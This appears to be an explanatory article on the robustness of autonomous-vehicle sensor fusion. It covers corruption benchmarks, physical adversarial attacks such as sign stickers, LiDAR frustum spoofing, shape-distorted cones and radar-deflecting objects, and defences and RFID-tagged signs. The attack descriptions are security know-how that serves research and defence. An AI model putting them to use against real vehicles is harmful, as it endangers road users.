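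*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* calls this property conservativeness, meaning that the calculated uncertainty is never smaller than the real one. In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues proved that no method gives a tighter guarantee than covariance intersection for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. For three or more, covariance intersection is still safe but not necessarily the tightest.

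The guarantee depends on each source reporting its uncertainty accurately. If a radar correctly reports a stopped car at 42 metres and a spoofed source reports it at 21 metres, both with a stated error of 0.2 metres, covariance intersection with equal weights puts the car at 31.5 metres and still gives an error of 0.2 metres. Software therefore has to check that the readings are compatible, for instance with Marzullo's intervals, before it averages them.

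## Tests on recorded driving data with blurred, false or missing sensor input

The calculations above assume that each source reaches its own conclusion with a known error rate. Many research detectors instead merge data from their sensors inside one neural network, where it is hard to tell from the design how much each sensor contributes. Researchers test this by damaging one sensor's data and measuring how much worse the output becomes. Their results suggest many fusion networks depend so heavily on one sensor that the other cannot replace it.

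### How the tests work

Most of these tests use nuScenes, a public collection of drives recorded with radar, a 32-beam LiDAR and six cameras that together cover a full 360 degrees. Its 1.4 million boxes mark the true positions of objects. Researchers score a trained model on the clean recordings, then blur the images, delete radar points or otherwise alter the data, and score the same model again. The original boxes are still correct because the objects in the scene have not moved, so the change in score measures the effect of the damage. All mAP scores in this section are on a 0-to-1 scale.

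### Blurred images and false radar points

Zhou and colleagues tested five trained camera-radar models in this way. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate how far away each part of an image is. They altered the camera images in eight ways. Three were ordinary blurs, similar to the effect of dust on the lens. Four were motion blurs, modelled on earlier research that used sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The last was the distortion caused by an extra lens in front of the camera. They altered the radar data by giving points the wrong distance, adding ghost points or removing real ones. They applied each alteration at three strengths, to only one sensor at a time.

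The table shows some results at the highest strengths. It gives mAP scores for the two detectors and mean depth errors, where lower is better, for the other two models.

| Model | Clean (camera tests) | Vertical motion blur | Clean (radar tests) | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRN (mAP) | 0.473 | 0.354 | 0.575 | 0.530 | 0.559 |
| RADIANT (mAP) | 0.363 | 0.272 | 0.380 | 0.365 | 0.370 |
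| Cam&mmWave (depth error) | 2.04 | 10.42 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 2.09 |
| DORN (depth error) | 2.38 | 10.33 | 2.26 | 2.64 | 2.31 |

Both detectors lost a quarter of their score on clean data under the strongest vertical blur, but only 8% and 4% under the largest radar distance errors. The contrast was greater for depth estimation, where Cam&mmWave's error grew fivefold under the blur and by 13% under the radar errors. Even the weakest vertical blur raised its error to 7.16. Some models were much more sensitive to one kind of blur than another. DORN's error, for example, reached 10.33 under vertical motion blur but only 4.68 under the strongest Gaussian blur, which smears the image evenly in all directions.

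Ghost points also did little harm. Adding half as many ghost points as there were real ones lowered CRN's mAP to 0.537 and RADIANT's to 0.372. Adding only a tenth as many raised the scores by 0.007 and 0.006. False points should not help a detector, so differences of this size are probably noise.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the contrast to how the models use each sensor. A camera supplies a value for every pixel, while the radar in nuScenes supplies a sparse set of points, so the networks draw most of their information from the images. The camera-first filter also removes many false radar points, and the software gives less weight to points it rates as doubtful. Depth models use the radar distances more directly than the detectors do, which would explain why radar errors affect them more. This explanation fits the designs, but Zhou and colleagues did not test it, for example by removing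 the filter.

### How far these results reach

The table has two clean columns because the starting scores differ between the camera and radar tests. *CRN* (2023), which introduced the CRN model, reports a score of 0.575 for its best version on the nuScenes test set, the same as one of CRN's two starting scores here. The other, 0.473, matches none of the overall scores in that paper's main results. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have used two versions of CRN, in which case the 25% and 8% losses are not for the same network. The difference between camera and radar losses probably still holds, since Cam&mmWave had the same starting score in both sets of tests and showed an even larger gap. However, a strong blur and a 200% distance error can't be compared on a common scale, so the size of the gap depends partly on how severely the researchers chose to degrade each sensor's data.

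The detection scores also leveled off as the damage increased. CRN scored 0.361 under medium vertical blur and 0.354 under the strongest. At the highest strength of all eight camera alterations, its score stayed between 0.353 and 0.373, and RADIANT's between 0.270 and 0.285. This is probably because Zhou and colleagues altered only the images from the front camera. Once the front image is useless, more blur cannot lower the score further, and the model can still use the other five cameras to detect objects to the sides and rear. The leveling off therefore does not necessarily show a limit on how much harm a bad camera can do to a fusion model.

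An older benchmark supports this explanation. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) removed the front image completely from DETR3D, a detector that uses only cameras. Its mAP fell from 0.349 to 0.258, a loss of 26%, close to the 25% that CRN and RADIANT lost. The models differ, so the close match may be partly luck. If it isn't luck, the match suggests that the radar did almost nothing to replace the blurred front view, since a detector with useful radar should have lost less than one without radar. Running CRN and RADIANT with a blank front image would test this directly. For the depth models, each depth map belongs to a single image, so no other camera can make up for the damage, which may be one reason their errors grew so much more.

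Zhou and colleagues removed at most 70% of the radar points, but the *CRN* paper tests complete sensor failure, using mAP for cars alone. CRN scored 0.688 with both sensors working, 0.438 with no radar and 0.128 with no cameras. These results confirm that CRN depends mainly on its cameras, but they also show that losing all of the radar lowers accuracy far more than losing 70% of its points. After either failure, CRN did worse than a simpler detector designed for the remaining sensor. A camera-only detector scored 0.494, and a radar-only detector scored 0.306. A car with CRN would therefore have detected other cars more accurately by switching to a separate single-sensor program after a sensor failed.

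### Camera-LiDAR detectors depend on the LiDAR

Detectors that combine cameras with LiDAR, instead of radar, depend more on the LiDAR than on the cameras. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares many detectors on nuScenes with either all the LiDAR points or all six camera images removed. The table shows the mAP for some of them, including the paper's own detector, MoME. The last three were trained with one sensor sometimes missing.

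| Detector | Both sensors | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras only) | 0.349 | unaffected | 0 |
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 0.562 | 0 | unaffected |
| BEVFusion | 0.685 | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.699 | 0 | 0.539 |
| SparseFusion | 0.710 | 0 | 0.597 |
| MetaBEV | 0.680 | 0.390 | 0.636 |
| CMT | 0.703 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| MoME | 0.712 | 0.425 | 0.636 |

Without LiDAR, BEVFusion detected almost nothing, even though all six of its cameras were working. The images still contained plenty of information, since DETR3D scores 0.349 from images alone, but BEVFusion had never learned to use them without LiDAR. Every fusion model tested in the 2022 benchmark had already scored zero in this situation.

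Losing cameras affects these detectors much less. *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its model had an mAP of 0.683 with the front image missing and 0.659, just 0.024 lower, with only the front image left.

These networks seem to depend on whichever sensor gives them the most useful data during training, whether camera or LiDAR, and they use the other as a supplement. BEVFusion's cameras make it more accurate in normal conditions, but if its LiDAR fails, the whole detector fails, however well the cameras work. BEVFusion therefore does not meet the assumption behind the previous section's calculations, that one source can still detect a hazard when the other fails.

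### Weather, misalignment and faults in both sensors

Sensor data can also be damaged without being lost completely. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, tested six camera-LiDAR detectors with 16 kinds of damage at three levels of severity. For example, they simulated fog that reduced visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres, or removed two, four or five of the six camera views. They also rotated one sensor's data relative to the other's by up to three degrees, or repeated old frames so that the two sensors were out of step. They measured what share of its score on undamaged data each detector kept, using the nuScenes detection score, which combines mAP with errors in position, size, direction and speed.

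Averaged over all 16 kinds of damage, BEVFusion kept 55% of its score on clean data, and CMT, the most robust of the six detectors, kept 67%. Is-Fusion scored highest on clean data but kept only 62% of that score. Accuracy on clean data is therefore a poor guide to which detector will be most robust.

Losing some camera views or most of the LiDAR's returns alone did little harm, but the two faults together made the detectors much worse. Fog and timing errors had little effect at the first two levels but a severe effect at the third, so a test in moderate fog could overstate how well a detector will perform in thick fog.

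Newer designs score better on average. *MambaFusion* (2026) reports a mean mAP of 0.685 on nuScenes-C, a set of simulated weather, noise, motion and object faults, which is a relative loss of 8.55% from clean data. The smaller version of *DepthFusion* (2025) averages 0.631, 0.067 below its clean score, and loses less than 0.03 in simulated weather. But these averages include many mild faults. When MambaFusion's LiDAR covered only part of the circle around the car, its score fell to 0.460. The effect of weather also depends on the task. Liu and colleagues tested four programs that map lane dividers, road edges and crossings, and simulated snow cut their mAP from 0.625–0.743 to 0.19–0.24.

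Recordings made in real bad conditions avoid the doubts about simulated weather, but they are harder to interpret. In the *CRN* paper, a camera-only detector's mAP falls from 0.393 by day to 0.168 at night. Much of this drop must have a cause other than darkness, because a LiDAR-only detector's mAP also falls, from 0.628 to 0.354, and LiDAR supplies its own light. The likely cause is that the night recordings contain a different mix of objects. CRN scored 0.304 at night, so adding radar still gave a large advantage over the camera alone.

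K-Radar is the main real-weather dataset for LiDAR and radar together, with both sensors recorded at the same time in a range of conditions. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) points out that many studies of detectors combining the two sensors train and test on the same types of weather. A detector trained on thousands of snowy scenes may do well in snow but still fail in a sandstorm if its training data included none.

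### Training with sensors missing

The simplest remedy is to remove sensor data at random during training. Park and colleagues blank the camera data in a third of cases, the LiDAR data in another third, and neither in the rest. The correct answers stay the same, so the training rewards the network for finding objects with whichever sensor remains.

Without LiDAR, CMT and MetaBEV, which were trained with missing sensors, score 0.383 and 0.390, while the ordinary fusion detectors score about zero. CMT and MetaBEV thus roughly match a camera-only detector, so a car that loses its LiDAR would still have reasonable camera perception, but not the LiDAR's accuracy. Training with missing sensors seems to lower scores on clean data only slightly, since CMT's clean score of 0.703 is within the range of detectors trained without missing sensors. However, these networks differ in many other ways, so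 measuring the effect properly would require training the same network with and without missing sensors.

How much the training helps also depends on the network. *RCBEVDet* (2024) compares its camera-radar detector with CRN after both had trained with missing data. As the researchers removed more of the radar data, CRN's mAP for cars fell by 0.045, 0.118 and 0.250, while RCBEVDet's fell by 0.009, 0.064 and 0.104. The paper attributes the smaller drops to a module that aligns the camera and radar features.

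### Choosing a sensor by its reliability

A network can also estimate which sensor to use at each moment. MoME does this separately for each possible object. It has three decoders, the parts of the network that turn features into detected objects. One uses only camera features, another uses only LiDAR features, and the third uses both. A small program called a router picks one decoder for each possible object, based on the camera and LiDAR features near its location. If mud covers one corner of a camera image, the router can use LiDAR alone for objects in that corner and both sensors everywhere else.

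Park and colleagues first trained the three decoders with both sensors intact. They then froze the decoders and trained the router on data with sensors randomly removed, teaching it to choose the camera decoder when the LiDAR was missing, the LiDAR decoder when the cameras were missing, and the joint decoder otherwise. Without LiDAR, MoME reached an mAP of 0.425, compared with 0.383 for the baseline, CMT. When the LiDAR covered only a third of the circle around the vehicle, MoME reached 0.506 and CMT 0.439. MoME also scored slightly higher on clean data, and its processing time was only slightly longer, at 274 milliseconds compared with 270 for CMT.

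Park and colleagues also tried a version with no router, which ran all three decoders and kept the most confident answer. Its clean mAP was only 0.334. The decoders had been trained separately, so their confidence scores were not comparable, and a poor answer could easily outscore a good one. The same problem can affect any late-fusion system that compares raw confidence scores from different detectors. This version's average score with damaged sensors was 113% of its clean score, which looks extremely robust only because the clean score was so low. Such percentages mean little without the clean score.

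The router is good at detecting missing data. With the cameras off, it sent every possible object to the LiDAR decoder, and with the LiDAR off, it sent 92% to the camera decoder. But in fog it sent 99% to the joint decoder, even more than the 94% in clean conditions, and it behaved similarly in rain, snow and darkness. MoME scored slightly higher than CMT in fog, 0.679 against 0.663, but the router can hardly account for much of the difference if it almost always chose the same decoder. It was trained to detect absent sensors, and a camera still produces an image in fog. A spoofed sensor also still produces data, which the attacker makes look normal, so there is little reason to expect this router to avoid it.

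Replacing or retraining a whole network may be impractical once it is in use. Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, designed an add-on for existing camera-LiDAR detectors. It takes the fused features, corrects unusual shifts in their overall statistics, suppresses areas that a faulty sensor has damaged and tries to restore weak signals. They report a gain of 0.044 mAP in low light but only 1.2% when camera images are missing. They say the add-on preserves the detector's normal performance because it changes the features very little when nothing is wrong.

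Zhou and colleagues propose checking the sensors against each other but have not tested this. Their method divides the gap between two distance estimates by the sum of their uncertainties. If a camera places a car at 30 metres, give or take 2, and a radar places it at 20 metres, give or take 0.5, the result is 10 / 2.5, or 4, which indicates a serious conflict. The software would then shift weight from the sensor it rates as less reliable to the other, or switch to a backup that relies mainly on one sensor. The two weights always add up to 1, so if thick fog degrades both sensors, the software cannot lower both weights and would need another signal to make the car slow down.

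### What recorded data cannot show

Software tested on a recording cannot change what happens next, because the car has already driven the route. If a detector misses a pedestrian in one frame, the test cannot show whether a real car would have detected the pedestrian half a second later and still stopped in time. If the detector reports an object that isn't there, the recorded car drives on, but a real one might have braked in front of a lorry.

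Simulation can fill part of this gap. In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) ran 18,356 simulated crossings of a junction without traffic lights and added errors to the car's perception in 9,661 of them. They altered the finished list of what the car had detected, so the results do not depend on any particular sensor. Missed objects, blind areas, phantom objects, drift in the angle of objects and delays significantly raised the odds of a collision. Linear drift in objects' positions brought the car closer to other vehicles but did not significantly increase collisions. mAP cannot capture these differences, and it does not measure delay at all because it scores each frame as if the detections had arrived instantly. The simulations covered only one type of junction, and the ranking of errors might differ on a motorway.

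Tests on recordings also provide little evidence of how often two sensors fail together, because the researchers decide when each fault happens and then measure the damage it causes. The tests described here do not include radio-readable codes, so they cannot show how much a code would help a network that has lost its main sensor.

The tests also do not show what a determined attacker could achieve. Zhou and colleagues fixed their alterations in advance, aimed only to lower the overall score and never altered both sensors together. An attacker who could watch the results and adjust would probably do more damage with the same amount of interference, especially to the radar, because a ghost point matters most if it passes the camera filter. However, blurring a moving car's camera view from the roadside is much harder than blurring a stored image. The measured losses could therefore underestimate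 or overestimate the effect of an attack on a real car.

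## Experiments that attack cameras, LiDAR and radar

Some researchers have made deceptive signs and objects and put them in front of working sensors to find out what an attacker could do on a road. Their results suggest that sensor fusion protects a car less than the usual argument for it implies, although many of the strongest attacks required full knowledge of the car's software.

### Stickers on stop signs

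*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes the best-known early experiment. Researchers put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern designed to make a particular sign classifier give a specific wrong answer. The classifier gave that answer in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle.

A car needs a detector, which must find a sign in the whole scene as well as name it, whereas a classifier only names a sign that already fills its picture. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) gives its finding in its title, and *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) cites it as evidence that the best detectors of the time resisted the stickers. Later researchers did deceive detectors, using patterns designed specifically against them. *Fooling a Real Car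 with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. Its altered signs worked consistently in real driving, even though the researchers had no access to the car's software.

### Tests on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, which gives better evidence of how common the weakness is than a test of one car. All four are from brands popular in the United States. Two recognise stop signs and three recognise 25 mph speed limit signs, making five combinations of car and sign.

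The researchers reproduced three published attacks that make a detector overlook a sign. They could not inspect the cars' software, so they designed each pattern against two publicly available detectors. They then tested whether it would transfer, meaning that it would also work on software it was not designed for. They ran each of the resulting 30 tests three times at 5 mph in a car park.

The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time and the altered signs in 28 of the 30 tests. In each of the other two tests, the attack hid a stop sign from the same car in all three runs, though that car still read every altered speed limit sign. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between detectors. The attack with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, had previously worked on an unidentified commercial car but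 failed on all four cars in this study.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the cars' memory for signs explains part of the gap. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory. Such a car needs to recognise a sign only once during its approach, so an attacker can make it accept a false sign by succeeding once, but must succeed throughout the approach to hide a real one.

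Suppose a car has m chances to recognise a sign as it approaches, and an attack works on each chance with probability x. A hiding attack then succeeds with probability xᵐ, and a false sign with probability 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ. If x is 50% and the car has five chances, hiding succeeds 3% of the time and the false sign 97%. Like the "either" rule for two sensors, the memory makes the car miss fewer signs but accept more false ones.

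Wang and colleagues applied a version of this model to three hiding attacks on public detectors whose workings the attacker knew completely. Averaged over distance, the attacks succeeded in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames. With memory included, the estimated success rates were 7%, 45% and 5%. These estimates probably exaggerate the protection, because multiplying the probabilities assumes they are independent. The pattern and the software stay the same throughout the approach, so an attack that works at one distance is more likely to work a metre later.

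Memory probably does not fully explain why the attacks failed. The car that missed the stop signs had this memory, while the only car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the cars' software and the public detectors may matter more. The low test speed may also have helped by giving the cars far more chances to recognise a sign. Covering 50 metres takes 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph.

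### The security argument for fusion

Stickers change what a camera records but barely affect LiDAR or radar data. Many engineers therefore regard fusion as a general defence, because an attacker must deceive the camera and the other sensors at the same time. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) state in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that as long as one source is unaffected, some possible fusion method could use it to correct the result.

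This argument depends on two premises, that the attacker has to deceive every source and that deceiving them all at once is hard. The first is doubtful even in theory, because a suitable fusion method may exist without a particular car using it. The argument also applies mainly to obstacles. LiDAR and ordinary radar cannot read a sign's face, so they can do little to correct a camera that misreads it.

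### When deceiving one sensor is enough

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested the first premise by changing only the camera images. They chose the camera because a printed pattern costs much less than equipment for deceiving a LiDAR, even though camera-LiDAR detectors get most of their accuracy from the LiDAR. They assumed the attacker knows the detector completely, and inserted patterns into nuScenes images as a camera would see them.

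In one attack, the pattern was placed on the road and reduced the mAP of the detector BEVFusion-PKU from 0.824 to 0.353, and its average precision for pedestrians from 0.990 to 0.242. The mAP of BEVFusion-MIT, a separate network with a similar name, fell from 0.886 to 0.553. The performance of the other four fusion detectors hardly changed.

The other attack put the pattern on the back of a car ahead and aimed to hide only that car. It worked on all six fusion detectors. Their average confidence score for the car fell from 0.728 to 0.156, while they still detected other objects as well as before. A camera-only detector's score fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so accurate LiDAR data gave the fusion detectors only slight protection.

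These losses are surprising because a BEVFusion detector kept 86% of its mAP without cameras in the sensor-loss tests. The percentages are not directly comparable, since the scenes and attacks differ, but a false image may well do more harm than no image. The network mixes misleading image features with correct LiDAR features, and its later layers receive only the mixture.

Cheng and colleagues traced the effect of the road pattern to the image-processing part of the network. Both BEVFusion detectors use a transformer, in which any part of an image can influence how the network interprets any other part. Most of the resistant detectors use a convolutional network, which works mainly on small neighbourhoods of pixels. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a convolutional network, the vulnerable areas were concentrated more on the objects themselves. Using a convolutional network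 should therefore help against patterns on the road, but not against a pattern on the car ahead.

The main tests used one recorded scene for each attack. The researchers designed the pattern using the first half of the scene and tested it on the second, so the results are weak evidence of how the attacks would work at other junctions. The road pattern also lost nearly all its effect when it was a few metres farther away. In a partly physical test, the researchers photographed volunteers and a printed pattern on a closed road, then combined the photographs with LiDAR data from a similar recorded scene. The average score for three pedestrians fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The researchers did not test the attack on a real automated car or on late fusion, which the open driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware use.

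In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) attacked the LiDAR instead, assuming an attacker who knows nothing about the perception software. They first added false LiDAR points without considering the camera image. Against some fusion programs, this succeeded less than 1% of the time because the camera image showed no matching object.

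They then placed the false points in line with a real vehicle. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so an object in its image could be anywhere in a frustum, a region that starts at the camera and widens with distance. False points halfway to a real car, in the same direction, therefore still match the car in the image. The software may then report an extra car, lose the real one or put it at the wrong distance.

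All eight programs in the study, three using only LiDAR and five combining it with a camera, were significantly vulnerable to this frustum attack. The attacker needed to know only roughly where the real vehicle was. The attack exploits the weakness that Ivanov and colleagues identified for intervals, where a false reading from a precise sensor can stay within the uncertainty of an imprecise one.

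Hallyburton and colleagues tested more than 75 million attack scenarios. Running that many with physical equipment would be impossible, so most of their evidence comes from false points added to recordings. They also confirmed that existing hardware could carry out the attack. In a simulator, attacks sustained over multiple frames deceived Apollo's tracking and control software.

How much an attacker gains from deceiving one sensor depends on the fusion system. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, measured this by adding deceptive objects to scenes and changing one object property at a time. Each property mainly affects one sensor. They recorded how far each change could shift the system's final confidence, then scaled the results so the sensors' shares add up to 1. A dash means the system does not use that sensor.

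| System | Type of fusion | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted Box Fusion | late | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
| BEVFusion | mid-level | 0.81 | 0.19 | – |
| CRFNet | mid-level | – | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| Radarnet | mid-level | 0.90 | – | 0.10 |
| LFusion | mid-level | – | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| RRPN | one sensor guides another | – | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| HD-FPNet | one sensor guides another | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.09 |

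Only Weighted Box Fusion gave its sensors similar influence. The other six methods depended mostly on one sensor. RRPN, the extreme case, uses radar to choose where to look for objects in the camera image, so it may never examine the part that contains an object the radar missed.

The table includes only one late-fusion method, but its results agree with the sensor-loss tests, where many networks failed without their main sensor. An attacker does not have to deceive every sensor in such networks. The premise that the attacker must deceive them all is more plausible for a system whose sensors reach separate conclusions.

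### One object that deceives several sensors

Cao and colleagues looked for a single object that both a camera and a LiDAR would miss. They changed the object's shape because this moves the LiDAR points and alters the object's appearance in the image, whereas stickers change its colour but not the shape that a LiDAR measures. They used full knowledge of the software to compute slightly distorted versions of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car.

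They tested these objects against four combinations of LiDAR and camera detectors from Apollo and Autoware, using 100 recorded scenes for each object. An attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, so no rule for merging their detections could have recovered it. Both detectors missed the cone and the bench in every scene, and the toy car in at least 91% of scenes.

Random distortions of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes. A car that usually detects cones with ordinary damage could therefore still miss one that an attacker has deliberately shaped.

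The distorted objects also worked in limited physical tests. On a miniature road with a real camera and LiDAR, Apollo's camera and LiDAR detectors both missed a 3D-printed cone in 18 of 20 positions. With an older LiDAR detector, which the researchers had not designed the cone to fool, both detectors missed it in 17 positions. At full size, the researchers tested only the LiDAR, using a cube instead of a cone. An older Apollo model detected the distorted cube in 1 of 108 frames and an ordinary cube in 84 of 99.

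In a driving simulator, Apollo hit the distorted cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the normal cone every time. Most people would probably not notice anything wrong with the distorted cone, since 105 survey participants generally judged that it looked as innocent as the normal one. Cao and colleagues did not test the complete attack on a real automated car or on networks that learn how to fuse the data. They suggested that adding radar might make the attack harder, but warned that an object's shape also affects its radar echoes.

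Zhu and colleagues tested an attack on all three sensors with a real vehicle. Their attacker also knows the whole system. They used two small objects, each with a visual pattern that misleads the image software and a surface that adds or blocks LiDAR points and deflects radar waves away from the receiver. The radar software discards echoes below a threshold as noise, so the target disappears if its echo becomes weak enough. Lowering the threshold would recover some weak echoes but also produce more false alarms.

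The test vehicle repeatedly drove towards another car from 30 metres to 5 metres away. Without the objects, the LiDAR detected the car in 97% of frames, the camera in 99% and the radar in 100%. With them, these figures fell to 4%, 7% and 0%, and all three sensors missed the car at the same time in 90% of frames. The results were similar at speeds from 5 to 20 mph and when another vehicle passed by.

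In one breakdown by distance, no sensor detected the target beyond 15 metres, and at least one detected it in 24% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Zhu and colleagues argue that the car might ignore these few detections, because tracking software commonly waits for several before accepting an object. By contrast, the commercial cars with sign memory kept a sign in memory after recognising it briefly. Accepting every brief detection of an obstacle would give the car a little more warning in this attack, but would also make it brake more often for objects that are not there.

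The researchers fed the test vehicle's detections into Apollo's planning software rather than let the vehicle crash. The vehicle would have stopped 8 metres short of the target without the attack, but would have hit it in both test scenes with the attack. These results don't account for any separate emergency braking system.

Zhu and colleagues also found evidence that adding a sensor can help against attacks that were not designed to deceive it. In 100 recorded scenes with simulated radar signals, they tested an earlier attack designed to deceive only a camera and a LiDAR. It hid the target from the camera 99% of the time and from the LiDAR about half the time, but never from the radar, so the three-sensor system always detected the target. Their own attack, designed for all three sensors, hid the target from the system in 94% of scenes.

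Another approach is to send a separate false signal to each sensor. Khan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, created false objects that appeared in matching positions in the camera image and the LiDAR data. These objects deceived a perception model in 85.5% of attempts, using 400 recorded scenes. This is good evidence that the software would accept two matching false readings. It is weak evidence that an attacker could produce them, because Khan put both readings directly into the data. On a road, an attacker would have to keep two signals aligned with each other and with a moving car. Zhu and colleagues consider it almost impossible to synchronise separate attacks on all three sensors for long enough.

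### Checking for physical consistency

Hallyburton and colleagues describe several defences that check whether sensor readings could all come from the same real scene. CARLO checks whether laser pulses appear to pass through a reported object, since a solid car would block most of them. ShadowCatcher looks for the shadow that a solid object leaves behind it in LiDAR data. LIFE compares the objects that the camera and LiDAR report, matches details in the image with LiDAR distances, and compares each sensor's data with a prediction.

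Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt the CARLO defence and found that it greatly reduced the success of simple LiDAR spoofing close in front of the car. In their tests, the ShadowCatcher defence performed worse than its designers had reported. The frustum attack got past the existing defences because its false points were consistent with a real vehicle in the camera image.

A distance check could catch some of these attacks if the camera's estimate were precise enough. A spoofed LiDAR reading that differs from the camera's estimate by 10 metres is a clear conflict if that estimate is uncertain by 2 metres, but is within the expected error if it is uncertain by 10. The vehicle's apparent size could help, because a car at half the distance should look twice as large in the image.

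The distorted cone poses a different problem for these checks because it is a real object. Its LiDAR points come from a solid surface, it leaves a real shadow, and it appears in the same place in the camera image. The two detectors also agree, since neither reports an obstacle. To catch the cone, software would have to treat solid surfaces as obstacles even when no detector has identified them. This might work, but the car would probably also stop for some harmless things, such as a drifting plastic bag.

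Making the detectors more resistant helped only partly. Cao and colleagues tried four ways of filtering or compressing the sensor data, and the best left the attack with a 66% success rate without making the detectors miss more normal cones. In a separate test with a bench, retraining one camera detector on distorted objects left a 69% success rate. Zhu and colleagues retrained their system to depend less on the locations their attack uses, and the attack still succeeded about half the time. An attacker who knew about a defence could probably do better, since Cao and colleagues note that other researchers have bypassed all four filtering methods by designing attacks around them.

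### Why a separate message can help

The three-sensor attack also shows that accidental failure rates can greatly understate the risk from an attacker. Without the deceptive objects, the radar never missed the target, and the LiDAR and camera would have missed it together in about 0.03% of frames if their errors were independent. All three sensors missed it in 90% of frames when the objects were present.

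Cameras, LiDAR and radar use different parts of the spectrum, but all three detect an object from waves that come off its surface. Someone who can change that surface, or put something in front of it, may affect all three. A radio tag on a signpost does not necessarily share this weakness, because its message does not depend on how the sign looks. An attacker would need another way to block or falsify the code.

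A radar-readable panel is less separate, because an object that deflects radar waves could hide the panel just as it could hide a car. Most of these experiments involved pedestrians, cars and cones, which neither kind of code would have protected. Codes can help most with signs, because a car often has only a camera to read them.

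## Prototype road signs that a radio reader or radar can read

A radio code can correct a fooled camera only if the car reads the code accurately and early enough to act on it. Researchers have built some signs with RFID tags, which need their own reader on the car, and others that reflect a code to the radar many cars already have. The prototypes show that a car can read a sign by radio, even in fog. Range is the bigger problem, because a car would often read a code on a stop sign too late to stop.

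### How a car reads a passive RFID tag

The tags that Suo and colleagues tested follow a common standard called EPC Gen 2 and work at radio frequencies of 860–960 MHz. Reading one takes four steps:

1. The reader on the car transmits a radio wave. The tag's antenna turns part of the wave into electricity, and the chip starts up once it has enough power.
2. The reader sends a query. The tag replies with a random 16-bit number, which it transmits by changing how strongly its antenna reflects the reader's wave.
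3. The reader acknowledges that number within a fixed time. This singles out one tag when several are in range.
4. The chosen tag sends its identity number and a checksum, which lets the reader detect a damaged message. To get anything else from the tag's memory, the reader has to send a further command.

The exchange can take hundreds of microseconds. A car at 50 km/h moves only 14 millimetres in a millisecond, so a successful exchange is easily fast enough. Delays come from failed exchanges, which the reader has to restart.

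The format of the tag's reply affects how often exchanges fail. EPC Gen 2 offers one fast format and several slower ones that resist noise better. The fastest of the slower formats gave more reads from a moving car than the fast format, which Suo and colleagues had expected to do best. They think this slower format best balances speed and protection from stray reflections outdoors.

### Street tests of RFID tags

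Suo and colleagues drove past tagged signs on a road around a university campus in Florida. The angle of the reader's antenna mattered more than anything else they varied. For the signs closest to the car, they recorded these numbers of reads:

| Antenna direction | 15 mph | 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Straight out to the side | 204 | 96 |
| Turned 45 degrees | 6,196 | 2,389 |

Turning the antenna made the path to the tag 41% longer, which by the fourth-power rule leaves a quarter of the returning signal. The number of reads still rose 25- to 30-fold. Suo and colleagues attribute this to the longer stretch of road over which the antenna can reach the tag. But with a 60-degree beam, that stretch only triples, so something else must have contributed. The tag's angle may have played a part, because a sign faces oncoming traffic and an antenna pointing straight out to the side meets the tag edge-on.

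Doubling the speed at least halved the number of reads. Signs farther from the car were also read far less often, except on a bend, where the curve kept a distant sign in the beam for longer. Tag height had a surprisingly large effect. A tag 30 centimetres below the reference height gave 54% more reads than one at that height, and ten times as many as one 30 centimetres above it. Radio waves reflecting off the ground probably strengthened the signal at the lower position. A tag that works on one signpost therefore may not work equally well on another.

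These figures are total reads, and a single read is enough to identify a sign. They don't measure how often the car passed a sign without reading it, which a designer would need to know to compare the code with the camera.

In a separate test, Suo and colleagues put tags on the road surface as lane markings and pointed an antenna down at the road on each side of the car. An antenna generally reads a nearby tag more often than a distant one, so the counts on the two sides indicate where the car is in its lane. Individual counts fluctuate a lot. Counting for four times as long halves the random error if the reads are independent, but the car has to finish counting before it could drift over the line. The measured positions closely matched those from a benchmark camera at 10 and 20 mph, but not at 40 mph.

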